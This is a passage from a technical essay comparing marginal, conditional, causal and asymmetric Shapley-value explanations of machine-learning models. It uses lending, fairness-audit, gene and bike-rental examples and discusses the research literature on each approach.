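With conditional draws, knowing that x₂ is 1 means knowing that x₁ is 1, so v(x₂) is 1. Feature x₂ therefore contributes 1/2 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, for an average of 1/4. With marginal draws, x₁ remains a fair coin flip after x₂ is known, so x₂ contributes nothing in either order.

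The conditional result violates a rule that Sundararajan and Najmi call the Dummy axiom. A feature i is a dummy if

f(xᵢ, the other features) = f(xᵢ′, the other features)

for any two values xᵢ and xᵢ′ and for every value of the other features. The axiom requires that a dummy receive zero credit. Marginal replacement always satisfies it. If f ignores feature i, it makes no difference to the average output whether i has its known value or a random one, so v(K ∪ {i}) = v(K) for every set K, and every contribution of i is zero.

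One of Shapley's original conditions gives nothing to a player who never changes v. A Shapley value can satisfy this condition and still violate the Dummy axiom, because that axiom concerns f. With conditional draws, x₂ changes v from 1/2 to 1, so it gets a share under Shapley's theorem. Janzing and colleagues reply that people who ask for an explanation care about f.

This can seriously mislead an auditor. The lender's model takes age as an input but ignores it. Each of the four applicants has a different age, so knowing an applicant's age is enough to know the prediction. When all three features are included, the conditional Shapley values for A are about −8.3 for income, −3.3 for debt and −8.3 for age. An auditor who read these figures as a description of the formula would conclude that the lender marks A down as heavily for being 24 as for earning 20. Marginal draws still give −30 for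 income, +10 for debt and 0 for age. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that a feature the model doesn't use, as a fairness rule may require, can still receive a large attribution in this way.

They also show that conditional credit can move in the wrong direction. Take f(x, y) = 100x + y, with three equally likely rows: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y always raises the output. Yet y gets a credit of about +16 in the row (1, 0) and about −8 in the row (1, 1), because x is always 1 in these data when y is 0. Someone who saw only the credits might think that raising y lowers the output.

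Their claim that conditional draws also violate linearity is less convincing. Linearity requires that the credits for a sum of two models equal the sum of the credits for each. In their example, one model is y² and the other is x, and y gets 22.5 from the first, nothing from the second and 13.25 from the sum. But they explain each model with only the feature it uses, and the sum with both. If every explanation includes both features, y gets 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, and linearity holds. The failure comes from the credit given to the unused feature, which is the Dummy problem again.

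Sundararajan and Najmi also fitted a sparse linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional Shapley values gave credit to the other seven as well. Some of that credit probably arose because they estimated the conditional distribution from patients with exactly the same values, and few patients match on a continuous measurement. When nobody else shares any of a patient's values, the method gives all ten features equal credit, whether or not they are related to one another.

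### Experiments with linear models

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two rules numerically, using linear models because they considered the right answer known for such models. If f(x) = α₀ + Σ αⱼxⱼ, a prediction differs from the average prediction by the sum of the terms αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), and they treated each term as its feature's true contribution.

The first two experiments used simulated, normally distributed features with random covariances. The first had three features and the second had ten. One coefficient was set to zero in the three-feature model and three in the ten-feature model, and the others were drawn at random. Each experiment had 1,000 runs. The third experiment used 10,299 rows of smartphone sensor data on human activity. Each of its 1,000 runs picked four of the 561 features at random, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and explained the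 prediction for a randomly chosen row. The marginal values came from the SHAP package and the conditional values from shapr.

The paper shows the errors as histograms, without summary statistics, and concludes that marginal values are the better choice. In the simulations, marginal values were most precise for features with a coefficient of zero.

However, the comparison favors marginal replacement by design. In a linear model, revealing feature j under marginal replacement changes its term from αⱼE[Xⱼ] to αⱼxⱼ, whichever other features are already known. Its Shapley value is therefore exactly αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), which the experiments take as the truth, so the only possible errors are sampling errors. A defender of conditional draws would reject that definition of the truth. The experiments do show that the two rules give noticeably different attributions on correlated data, including real sensor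 data, but the case for preferring one of them has to come from the causal argument and the Dummy axiom.

### Can credit for an unused feature reveal a proxy?

Defenders of conditional values reply to the Dummy axiom that a model may leave out race or gender and still depend on it indirectly through correlated features, called proxies. A rule that gives zero credit to every unused feature will never reveal this dependence.

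Chen and colleagues demonstrate this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, which supports each rule for a different purpose. Using US health survey data (NHANES) on 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict whether a person would die within five years. The model used age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). Marginal Shapley values gave BMI no credit. When they calculated conditional values for all five features, assuming the features are jointly normal, BMI received credit and the other features became relatively less important. BMI received credit because it is a good predictor of waist circumference, which the model does use. Chen and colleagues suggest that the same method could expose a model that relies on a sensitive feature its developers deliberately excluded.

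They also make a large concession, that an analyst could find such stand-ins in other ways, for example with a correlation analysis. When BMI is the first feature to become known, its contribution is the average prediction for people with that BMI minus the average prediction for everyone. Anyone with the predictions and the BMI figures can estimate this difference without computing a Shapley value. When BMI becomes known later, its contribution is what it adds to the features already known. The Shapley value averages all of these contributions into one number that doesn't identify the proxy.

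Marginal replacement allows a more specific test, which Datta and colleagues had already described. They take Q to be the gap in favorable decisions between two groups and measure how much each input affects it. The analyst needs to know each person's group, but group membership need not be an input to the model. In their income classifier, marital status had more influence than sex on the gap between men and women. In the arrests classifier, drug history was correlated with race, but they found that using it narrowed the racial gap. A correlation analysis would have listed drug history as a possible proxy without showing whether it widened or narrowed the gap.

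The proxy argument is therefore a reason to look beyond the excluded feature's credit, but not much reason to prefer conditional values for that search. It also shows that someone could easily misread a marginal value of zero. The zero means that the function ignores the feature, but the model may still treat the groups differently. Datta and colleagues say that removing a protected attribute from the inputs is not enough to prevent discrimination.

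Another response is to weaken the axiom. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes that a feature must get zero credit only if neither the model nor the probability density of the data changes with it. Under that version, BMI may get credit in the mortality model, because the density depends on BMI. If the density never changes with a feature, that feature is independent of the rest, and the two kinds of draw agree anyway. The weaker axiom removes the contradiction, but it won't satisfy an auditor who wants to know whether the formula uses a feature.

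### What its defenders concede about unreal inputs

The zero attribution for x₂ in the coin-flip example depends on an input that never occurs. To calculate v(x₂) at (1, 1), marginal replacement averages f(1, 1) and f(0, 1), though the two coins never differ. We know f(0, 1) is 0 because the formula is x₁, but a model fitted to such data could output something else there without making any errors on real rows. The Dummy axiom also covers these inputs, since it requires equality for every value of the other features, including impossible ones. The do-operator argument establishes which inputs an intervention produces, but not that the model's outputs for them are reliable or interesting.

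Defenders can answer that the model is a function with an output for each of these inputs, even if no one like that ever applies. Datta and colleagues compare their access to the model with ordinary software testing, where the tester controls every input. This defense is strongest when the question is whether a program uses a forbidden input at all, and weaker when the amount of credit given to a feature depends on predictions for people who can't exist.

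Datta and colleagues acknowledge that the Shapley value involves no assumptions about which interventions are possible or desirable, and they allow other distributions for the new values. They leave images and speech to future work because a single pixel or sound sample has no clear meaning by itself.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a fixed baseline, and suggest averaging over random ones when no single baseline stands out. A fixed baseline lets the analyst choose the comparison. When explaining a loan refusal, for instance, the analyst can give the baseline the applicant's own age, so that all the credit goes to things the applicant could change. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that their fixed-baseline method is the only one that satisfies a list of axioms including Dummy. But they admit that it tends to build more unrealistic inputs than Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight line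 from the baseline to the real input. In an image, for example, their method mixes black pixels with real ones.

A random baseline can also give unequal credit to features that the formula treats alike. If f = x₁ + x₂ and both features have the value 2, the one with the lower average gets more credit. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues see nothing wrong with it, since the value further from its average contributes more to an unusual output.

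Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors, so that an analyst could change one factor at a time without creating unrealistic inputs.

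## The case for staying within the data

The argument for conditional draws starts with a person who learns an applicant's features one at a time and revises a guess about the model's prediction after each one. A sensible person would use everything the known features imply about the unknown ones, and so would never combine an income of 20 with a debt of 30. Sarpong and Commey likewise describe the conditional value as the change in the expected prediction after someone observes a feature.

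In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland argue that v(S) should be as close as possible to the prediction when only the features in S are known. The conditional expectation is the closest, because no other guess based on S has a smaller average squared error. They regard KernelSHAP's marginal draw as only a computational shortcut and warn that the resulting explanations can be very wrong, even for a linear model.

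*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional value function standard in Shapley-based explanation. But recent releases of tools such as TreeSHAP default to the marginal one, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

### Two correlated features in a linear model

For a linear model, Aas and colleagues show that the conditional v(S) has a simple form: leave the known features at their actual values and set each unknown feature to its average given the known ones. Two features are enough to show what this does to the credits. Let f = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and let X₁ and X₂ be jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. Someone who knows x₁ expects X₂ to be r x₁, and someone who knows x₂ expects X₁ to be r x₂. Therefore

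v(neither) = 0

v(x₁) = b₁x₁ + r b₂x₁

v(x₂) = b₂x₂ + r b₁x₂

v(both) = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

If x₁ becomes known first, it contributes v(x₁) − v(neither) = b₁x₁ + r b₂x₁. If it becomes known second, it contributes v(both) − v(x₂) = b₁x₁ − r b₁x₂. The average of the two is

φ₁ = b₁x₁ + (r/2)(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂)

and the same steps for x₂ give

φ₂ = b₂x₂ − (r/2)(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂).

The first term in each line is the marginal Shapley value. The second term moves credit from one feature to the other without changing the total. For x₁, it is the average of the adjustments from the two feature orders. When x₁ comes first, it gains r b₂x₁ because it helps predict X₂. When it comes second, it loses r b₁x₂ because that part of its contribution was already predicted from x₂.

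Suppose the two thermometers both read 1, and the model adds the first reading to twice the second, so b = (1, 2) and the prediction is 3.

| Correlation | Credit for x₁ | Credit for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 1.45 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Marginal replacement gives 1 and 2 at every correlation. Someone who prefers the conditional credits can point to the last row. If the thermometers always agree, the formulas x₁ + 2x₂, 2x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ give identical outputs, so the outputs give no reason to split the credit 1 to 2. The derivation also confirms the objection about unused features, since x₂ still gets a credit of (r/2)b₁x₂ when b₂ is zero.

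Aas and colleagues tested the independence assumption in simulations. With three equally correlated normal features and a linear model, all their methods for estimating conditional Shapley values were more accurate than the original KernelSHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. But they measured error against the true conditional values, while Janzing and colleagues introduced the opposite bias by treating the marginal values as the truth, so neither set of experiments can show which target is right. The simulations by Aas and colleagues do show that even a weak correlation makes the independence assumption a poor way to approximate conditional values.

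Aas and colleagues also explained a model of mortgage default that used 28 summaries of customers' bank balances and transactions over a year. They compared the two methods on two customers and got quite different credits. For one customer, the credit for the variability of the credit card balance changed sign. Nobody knows the true credits for real data, so they looked at the inputs each method drew. Marginal draws combined lowest and highest account balances in ways far outside the training data, while their own draws stayed within its range.

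### Different formulas with the same predictions

The applicants' table shows why such inputs are a problem. Applicants with an income below 50 all owe 10, and those with a higher income all owe 30. If d(income) is the debt given by this rule, then debt − d(income) is zero for all four applicants, so adding any multiple of it to the lender's formula leaves their predictions unchanged. The table below gives applicant A's credits for three such formulas, leaving age aside.

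| Formula | Predictions for A, B, C, D | Marginal credits (income, debt) | Conditional credits (income, debt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| income − debt | 10, 30, 30, 50 | −30, +10 | −15, −5 |
| income − d(income) | 10, 30, 30, 50 | −20, 0 | −15, −5 |
| income + debt − 2d(income) | 10, 30, 30, 50 | −10, −10 | −15, −5 |

Under marginal replacement, A's debt helps, does nothing or hurts, depending on the formula, even though all three formulas give every applicant in the population the same prediction. In statistical terms, the data do not identify the formula. Conditional credits are the same in all three rows because they depend only on predictions for real applicants.

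Frye and colleagues state the argument in general terms. Suppose d hidden factors generate n features with almost no noise. The features then satisfy n − d constraints like debt − d(income) = 0. Adding any of these constraints to any of the model's n inputs gives an n(n − d)-dimensional family of models that all behave identically on the data. They conclude that conditional values measure how much the model depends on the information in a feature rather than on the feature's place in the formula.

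They found a similar pattern in a neural network that predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. A second network had the same test accuracy and made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data. In the second network, the marginal Shapley value for sex was zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks. An auditor who took that zero as a sign of equal treatment would have been reassured about the second network, even though it behaved almost exactly like the first. However, if the networks' disagreements on the other 1.5% of the data mostly favored one sex, part of the difference in marginal values would reflect a real difference in treatment.

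Supporters of marginal draws can reply that the three lending formulas are different programs, and that the marginal credits describe the differences correctly. This reply is good when a person wrote the formula but weaker when a computer fitted it, because the training data don't determine which formula in the family the computer will produce. The result can also depend on the type of model or on the random numbers that start the training. Frye and colleagues therefore call marginal replacement an uncontrolled way to study a formula, and they report that it often credited the wrong features in an outlier-detection task with a known answer.

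### Models that almost agree

Two trained models seldom agree exactly, so it also matters how much the credits can change when predictions change slightly. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, study this question. They measure the distance between models f and g on real rows only:

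‖f − g‖ = √( average of [f(X) − g(X)]² )

For conditional Shapley values they prove that

√( Σᵢ average of [φᵢ(f) − φᵢ(g)]² ) ≤ ‖f − g‖

so the credits, taken together, never differ by more than the predictions do.

Shapley values are linear, so the difference between the credits for f and g equals the credits for h = f − g. When the features become known in a given order, each one changes the best guess of h. These changes are uncorrelated because each best guess already includes everything the earlier features reveal. Their mean squares therefore add up to the variance of h, which is at most ‖h‖². Averaging the changes over all orders cannot increase this sum.

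Marginal values have no such guarantee. First, a model's behavior on the data may not determine its marginal values. Miroshnikov and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 inside a small rectangle where no real row falls, and 0 everywhere else. On the data, it is identical to a model that always outputs 0. But some spliced rows land in the rectangle, so the two features get nonzero marginal credits, even though they get none in the constant model.

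Even when every combination of values is possible, marginal credits can be arbitrarily large compared with the predictions. Suppose two thermometers measure a temperature with variance 1, each with an independent error with standard deviation 0.01, and the model is 10(x₁ − x₂). The model's output has a standard deviation of about 0.14, while the marginal credits, 10x₁ and −10x₂, each have a standard deviation of about 10 and almost cancel. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that if the errors shrink while the multiplier grows at a suitable rate, the output goes to zero and the marginal credits grow without limit. By their bound, the conditional credits go to zero with the output.

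This matters to lenders who retrain their models regularly. US rules require a lender that rejects an application to send the consumer a notice explaining which attributes contributed to the decision. With marginal credits, an applicant could get different reasons from two versions of a model that make nearly the same decisions. Nevertheless, Miroshnikov and colleagues, who worked at a US financial company, recommend marginal credits when the lender has to explain the model itself. Their remedy is to group dependent features and treat each group as one player. If the groups are independent of one another, marginal and conditional draws give the same group credits. For applicant A, income and debt together get −20 under all three formulas, but the lender can no longer say how much of that came from debt.

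### When the model is as accurate as possible

Conditional values also have a clear meaning when the model is ideal. Suppose a classifier outputs the true probability of the label y for every combination of features, p(y | x). Averaging this output over the unknown features, given the known ones, yields

v(S) = Σ p(x_rest | x_S) p(y | x_S, x_rest) = p(y | x_S)

by the law of total probability, with an integral for continuous features. The result no longer mentions the model. It is the best possible prediction of the label from the features in S, so each feature gets credit for how much it helps to predict the label. Frye and colleagues call this the optimal-model limit. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove a similar result for numerical outcomes: if the outcome equals f(X) plus noise that is independent of the features, the conditional explanation of f is also the conditional explanation of the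 outcome.

Every prediction from the lender's model is off by 2. A model with no error would predict 12 for A instead of 10, and A's conditional credits would be −13 for income and −5 for debt, compared with −15 and −5 now. So the lender's conditional credits come close to describing how income and debt relate to repayment in this population.

Frye and colleagues checked the limit on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest to predict whether a person had ever taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the person had taken ecstasy or mushrooms. The forest was about 82% accurate on test data, compared with about 57% for always guessing the more common answer. Because the features have so few possible combinations, the researchers could make conditional draws directly from people with matching answers, without a generative model.

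They then trained a separate forest on each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets of the features and computed Shapley values with each forest's accuracy as v(S). A feature's credit is then the average gain in accuracy from adding it to the inputs. These credits agreed with the original forest's conditional Shapley values, averaged over the data. The values from TreeSHAP's built-in approximation to the conditional version did not agree with these credits and roughly followed the marginal values instead.

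The check confirms that researchers can use conditional values to find the most predictive features without training a thousand models. It doesn't show how the original forest combined its inputs, because the comparison comes from other forests. As a model improves, its conditional explanation depends more on the data and less on how that particular model works. This helps someone studying drug use but makes the explanation less useful for finding a fault in the forest.

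### A rule for valid explanations

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, propose making agreement with the data part of the definition of an explanation. Under their definition, a feature's score is valid if and only if the data distribution supports it. The analyst has to build the explanation from the data set as it is, and any modification that changes the underlying distribution makes the scores invalid. Marginal Shapley values fail because they use rows spliced together from different cases. Shapley values from models retrained on every subset of features pass, as do methods that fit a simple model to real rows near the case being explained. Exact conditional draws should also pass, since they leave the distribution unchanged.

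Li and Ting also introduce DFAX, a fast method that never queries the classifier on a new input. For each feature, it estimates how common the person's value is among rows with the same predicted class, then subtracts how common it is among all other rows. However, it scores each feature separately. If a classifier outputs whether two fair coins differ, each coin shows heads equally often in both classes, so both get a score of zero, even though together they determine the output. Conditional Shapley values would give each coin half the credit.

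Li and Ting's experiments also rely on the kind of input that their definition excludes from explanations. On ten data sets, they replaced the features that each method ranked highest with random numbers and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. DFAX did much better than SHAP, with an average score of 0.32 against 0.52, where lower is better. Li and Ting reply that they modify rows this way only to evaluate finished explanations. But if a classifier's behavior on the modified rows is irrelevant, good results on them are weak evidence for DFAX.

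Agreement with the data is also not enough by itself. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) points out that an algorithm could generate explanations for an image classifier by randomly choosing changes that keep the picture realistic, without using the classifier. These explanations would fit the structure of the data but explain nothing about the classifier. The paper therefore requires an explanation to relate to both the model and the data.

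Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that nobody can interpret a model without knowing how the features in its training data are related. In one of their examples, X₂ is independent of the outcome Y, and X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model is x₁ + x₂, which recovers Y exactly. Its weight on X₂ only cancels the noise in X₁. If the features were independent, the same weights would mean that the model adds two separate pieces of evidence.

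This supports the premise behind conditional draws, but Haufe and colleagues don't endorse the draws. They want a feature to get credit only if it is statistically related to the outcome, and they list both marginal and conditional SHAP among the methods that break this rule. If Y and X₂ are independent standard normal variables, and x₁ and x₂ are both 1, marginal replacement credits X₂ with 1 of the prediction of 2. Conditional replacement still credits it with 0.75, because X₂ is useful once X₁ is known.

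### Inputs that the data did not contain

A model gives an output for every input it accepts, and someone may eventually submit an input that was not in the training data. Suppose a new applicant has an income of 60 and a debt of 10, which the lender's rule allows. The three formulas that agreed on all four earlier applicants now predict loans of 50, 30 and 10. Their conditional credits were identical, so the lender could not have used them to foresee this disagreement. Their marginal credits differed because calculating them already involved inputs like this one.

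Haufe and colleagues note that a model can perform poorly if it relies on correlations that are missing where people use it. Li and Ting's definition doesn't cover this situation, because they explicitly assume that the training data, the reference data and the case to be explained all come from the same distribution. They accept that marginal methods serve a different aim, understanding the model over the whole input space, but think this aim has few practical uses. They seem to dismiss it too quickly, since a lender's applicants, for example, may change after a recession or a new marketing campaign.

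Marginal draws test only one kind of change, in which the known and unknown features become independent. A recession might lower incomes and raise debts together, and drawing the two independently would simulate it poorly. A lender worried about a recession would learn more by running the model on plausible recession applicants.

Marginal explanations may also be easier to understand. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues asked analysts to rate several Shapley variants. The analysts found the clearest variant to be the one that draws every missing feature independently. This variant creates the most unrealistic rows, so clarity is not evidence that the credits are based on realistic inputs.

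Taufiq and colleagues proposed a compromise, which *RelShap* (2026) describes. It sets the known features by hand, as in marginal replacement, but keeps only the completed rows that fall within a region of realistic inputs. If the lender's debt rule defines that region, applicant A gets −25 for income and +5 for debt under the original formula, between the marginal and conditional answers. Under the second formula, income − d(income), A gets −20 and 0. The method can therefore distinguish formulas that treat possible future applicants differently, without using applicants who break the rule. It can still credit an unused feature, since applicant C would get +5 for debt under the second formula. For most data sets, no simple rule marks the boundary, so the analyst has to train a classifier to recognize realistic rows, and the credits may depend on its quality.

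## The case for choosing by purpose

A rejected borrower who asks which features matter wants to know what one lender's model did with their application. A cancer biologist who asks the same question wants to know which genes are associated with a drug response, and has no special interest in the model, since many others might fit the data equally well. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues therefore match marginal draws to the borrower's goal and conditional draws to the biologist's. They consider neither draw right in general, but they think most uses of explanations resemble the borrower's. The Dummy axiom, which gives no credit to any feature the model doesn't use, suits the borrower's goal but not the biologist's.

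They ran one experiment for each purpose. In both, the result depends heavily on how they measured success.

### Lowering a predicted risk of default

For the borrower's question, Chen and colleagues used loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether an applicant would default, computed both kinds of Shapley value and ranked each applicant's features by each kind. They then set up to ten of the top features to their averages, one at a time, and recorded the predicted log odds of default after each change. The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. They fell much further with the marginal ranking.

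The measure makes this result almost inevitable. In a logistic regression the log odds are a linear function of the features, so each marginal Shapley value is again the feature's coefficient times its distance from the average. Setting the feature to its average removes exactly that amount. An applicant who works down the list from the largest marginal value has therefore reduced the log odds as much as possible after any number of changes.

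The lender's four applicants show how the conditional ranking misleads. Applicant A's marginal credits are −30 for income and +10 for debt. Raising A's income to the average of 50 would add 30 to the prediction, while moving A's debt to the average of 20 would lower it by 10, so A should leave the debt alone. The conditional credits are −15 for income and −5 for debt, which wrongly makes the debt look like a handicap too.

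The experiment shows that the two rankings differ enough on real loan data to matter to an applicant. It is not independent evidence that marginal credits are correct, because it measures only the model's response. Chen and colleagues did not check whether applicants could make the changes, or whether people who made them would repay more often.

### Finding 40 genes among 1,000

For the biologist's question, they used real gene expression data from patients with acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' expression levels plus noise, so they knew which genes a good ranking should find. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of each kind of Shapley value. Both rankings beat a random order, but the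 conditional one included more of the 40 genes up to each position in the list.

When several genes rise and fall together, a Lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, and it may keep the wrong one. Suppose x₁ affects the response, x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with it, and the Lasso puts all the weight b on x₂. With marginal draws, x₁ gets no credit for any patient. With conditional draws, the two-feature formula for a linear model gives x₁ a credit of 0.45bx₁. If both genes are normally distributed with the same variance, the average size of x₁'s credit is about 72% of that of x₂'s. A biologist who tests the genes ranked highest by conditional credit would probably test both.

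Conditional draws would also credit a gene that had no effect on the response but was correlated with x₂. In this experiment the extra true genes outweighed such false positives, but that need not happen in every data set. The score counts true causes near the top of the list, whether or not the model uses them, so it favors spreading credit whenever the model has dropped some true causes.

Chen and colleagues also spread the credit by replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net and ranking the genes by marginal values. This worked about as well as the Lasso with conditional values and took seconds instead of six hours. The biologist can switch models because the model is only a tool for studying the genes, whereas a borrower has to accept the lender's model. The experiment therefore supports choosing by purpose, but it gives the biologist little reason to prefer conditional draws when a different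 model will do. Chen and colleagues tested only linear models and left open whether this works for others.

### Does the right purpose rescue Shapley values?

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, start from the same two failings but draw the harsher conclusion that Shapley values are not a good general measure of feature importance. They call the choice of draw a "catch-22" because marginal draws rely on unrealistic inputs, while conditional draws require extra modeling and a decision about which features to include.

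A redundant feature shows why the choice of features matters. Suppose the lender also records each applicant's monthly repayment, which is a fixed fraction of the debt. The formula doesn't use it, and anyone who knows the debt already knows the repayment. Yet applicant A's conditional credits change:

| Features included | Income | Debt | Monthly repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and debt | −15 | −5 | – |
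| Income, debt and repayment | −13.3 | −3.3 | −3.3 |

The two forms of debt together now get −6.7 instead of −5, because one or the other comes before income more often. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function could disagree in this way if only one counted a sensitive feature and its exact proxy separately.

Chen and colleagues reply that having two kinds of Shapley value is not a flaw, because each is meaningful in its proper context. This is a good answer to the complaint that the two contradict each other, since they measure different things. It also helps with unrealistic inputs, because a borrower who plans to change one feature wants to know what the model will output for the changed application, even if the training data contained nothing like it. But the reply doesn't solve the problem of redundant features, which affects the biologist most because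 many genes nearly duplicate one another.

Kumar and colleagues raised an objection that applies to the loan experiment, although their paper came out before it. They argue that a Shapley value doesn't correspond to any particular action. The value is an average of several contributions, and only one of these is the effect of changing that input alone. The others assume that other inputs have changed too. The loan experiment could not have revealed this problem because it used a linear model, in which all of a feature's contributions are equal.

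When features interact, a feature's attribution can differ from the effect of changing that feature alone. Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the applicant has both enough income and enough savings, and an applicant who has neither is compared with a successful one. Income and savings each get an attribution of −1/2, but raising only one of them would still leave the applicant rejected.

Kumar and colleagues give an example with a single feature. A model computes the score 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average score is 0. Someone with x = 1 has the highest possible score, 2, and x gets a credit of +2. That person might think raising x would help, but it would lower the score.

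In another of their examples, a model multiplies several independent features that each average zero. The expected output is zero unless every feature is known, so each feature gets an equal share of the output, regardless of its value. Because the features are independent, marginal and conditional draws give the same result, and choosing between them cannot help. Equal shares are a defensible way to divide a joint product, but they don't help someone decide which feature to change. Running the model on the proposed change is better for that purpose.

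### When a change spreads to other features

Running the model on a changed application works if only the application changes. Someone might instead want to know what would happen if an attribute changed in the world. A pay rise, for example, could lead a person to borrow more, which would change the debt field too. A real change in an attribute alters the features it affects, but not the ones that cause it. Marginal draws don't adjust the effects, while conditional draws adjust every correlated feature, including causes. The analyst therefore needs a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, to identify which features would change.

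Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, build such a graph into the value function:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Janzing and colleagues wrote the same formula, but their do-operator overwrites only the numbers given to the model. Heskes and colleagues apply the operator to the attributes themselves, so the unknown features respond to the change according to the graph.

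One of their examples involves season, temperature and bike rentals. Suppose a model predicts 100 rentals for each degree Celsius and ignores everything else. Temperatures average 3 degrees in winter, 10 in spring, 21 in summer and 14 in autumn, so the average prediction over the year is 1,200. Suppose we also add a third feature, ice cream sales, which follows the temperature exactly. On a winter day of 13 degrees, the model predicts 1,300 rentals.

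| Method | v(season) | v(ice cream sales) | Credit for season | Credit for temperature | Credit for ice cream sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 | +100 | 0 |
| Conditional | 300 | 1,300 | −300 | +200 | +200 |
| Causal | 300 | 1,200 | −450 | +550 | 0 |
| Asymmetric | 300 | not used | −900 | +1,000 | 0 |

Conditional draws give ice cream sales a credit of 200 because someone who knows the sales can work out the temperature. Under the causal rule, v(ice cream sales) stays at 1,200 because selling more ice cream doesn't warm the air. Changing the season to winter cools the air, which lowers the prediction by 900. Season therefore contributes −900 when it is added before temperature and nothing when it is added after, for an average of −450.

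The last row uses a method proposed a year earlier in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019). It keeps conditional draws but averages only over the orders in which known causes come before their effects. The only such order here is season, temperature, ice cream sales. Season gets the whole −900, and temperature gets +1,000 because the day is 10 degrees warmer than a normal winter day. On an autumn day of 13 degrees, season would get +200 and temperature −100. Marginal draws give temperature +100 on both days, and Heskes and colleagues object that this hides the difference between a warm winter day and a cool autumn one.

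If someone asks how much winter changes the prediction, the right answer is −900. The causal value of −450 averages that effect with the zero effect winter has when the temperature is already fixed. Heskes and colleagues don't insist on either version. They cite one theory that people judge causes by imagining several scenarios, which fits the causal average, and another that people mostly blame the first cause in a chain, which fits the asymmetric value.

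### The same data with different causal graphs

The data alone cannot supply the arrows. Heskes and colleagues demonstrate this with a model f = βx₂ that ignores x₁. Both features average zero, and the average of X₂ given x₁ is αx₁. Four different causal structures can produce the same joint distribution, and the credit for x₁ depends on which one is true:

| Reason for the dependence | Conditional | Asymmetric with conditional draws | Causal | Asymmetric with causal draws |
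|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ causes x₂ | αβx₁/2 | αβx₁ | αβx₁/2 | αβx₁ |
| x₂ causes x₁ | αβx₁/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A hidden factor causes both | αβx₁/2 | αβx₁/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Each causes the other | αβx₁/2 | αβx₁/2 | αβx₁/2 | αβx₁/2 |

Marginal credit for x₁ is zero in every case. Its conditional credit doesn't change between cases either, even though changing x₁ would not affect x₂ if x₂ is the cause or if a hidden factor drives both. Frye and colleagues' method corrects the error when x₂ is the cause, but not when a hidden factor drives both, because then there is no reason to put either feature first. The choice is hard for obesity and sleep apnea, for example, because they may worsen each other, or a genetic predisposition may cause both.

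Asymmetric values have the advantage of needing only part of the graph. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict income and assumed only that age, sex, native country and race come before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small conditional Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

An analyst can also reverse the order to look for discrimination. In a simulated university, 62% of men and 38% of women gain admission, but only because more women apply to the more competitive department. If the analyst regards the choice of department as a fair reason for the difference, they put department before gender, and gender gets no credit. In a second simulation, men at the university also recommend other men more often, and these referrals aren't in the data. The admission rates hardly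 change, at 64% and 36%, but gender now gets credit even when it comes after department.

This flexibility makes the result sensitive to the analyst's assumptions. Suppose a model outputs 1 when two independent fair coins differ. When the output is 1, each coin gets a credit of 1/4. Heskes and colleagues show that if the analyst assumes a causal link from the first coin to the second, even one with zero strength, the asymmetric credits become 0 and 1/2, while the causal values stay at 1/4 each. Kumar and colleagues also regard sensitivity to prior causal knowledge as a serious limitation, although they note that asymmetric values solve the redundant-copy problem if the copy is a known effect of the original.

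### Genes and tumor stage

*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, March 2026) shows how much the order can matter. The study used gene data, tumor stage, gender, age and the side of the tumor to predict relapse-free survival for 845 patients with colorectal cancer. It scored its model, a kind of random forest, by the C-index, which is roughly the share of patient pairs that the model ranks correctly by survival. A random guess scores 0.5.

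The full model scored 0.754 on 169 test patients, and a model without the gene data scored 0.731. The difference of 0.023 measures only what the genes add to the other features, and tumor stage already carries much of the same information.

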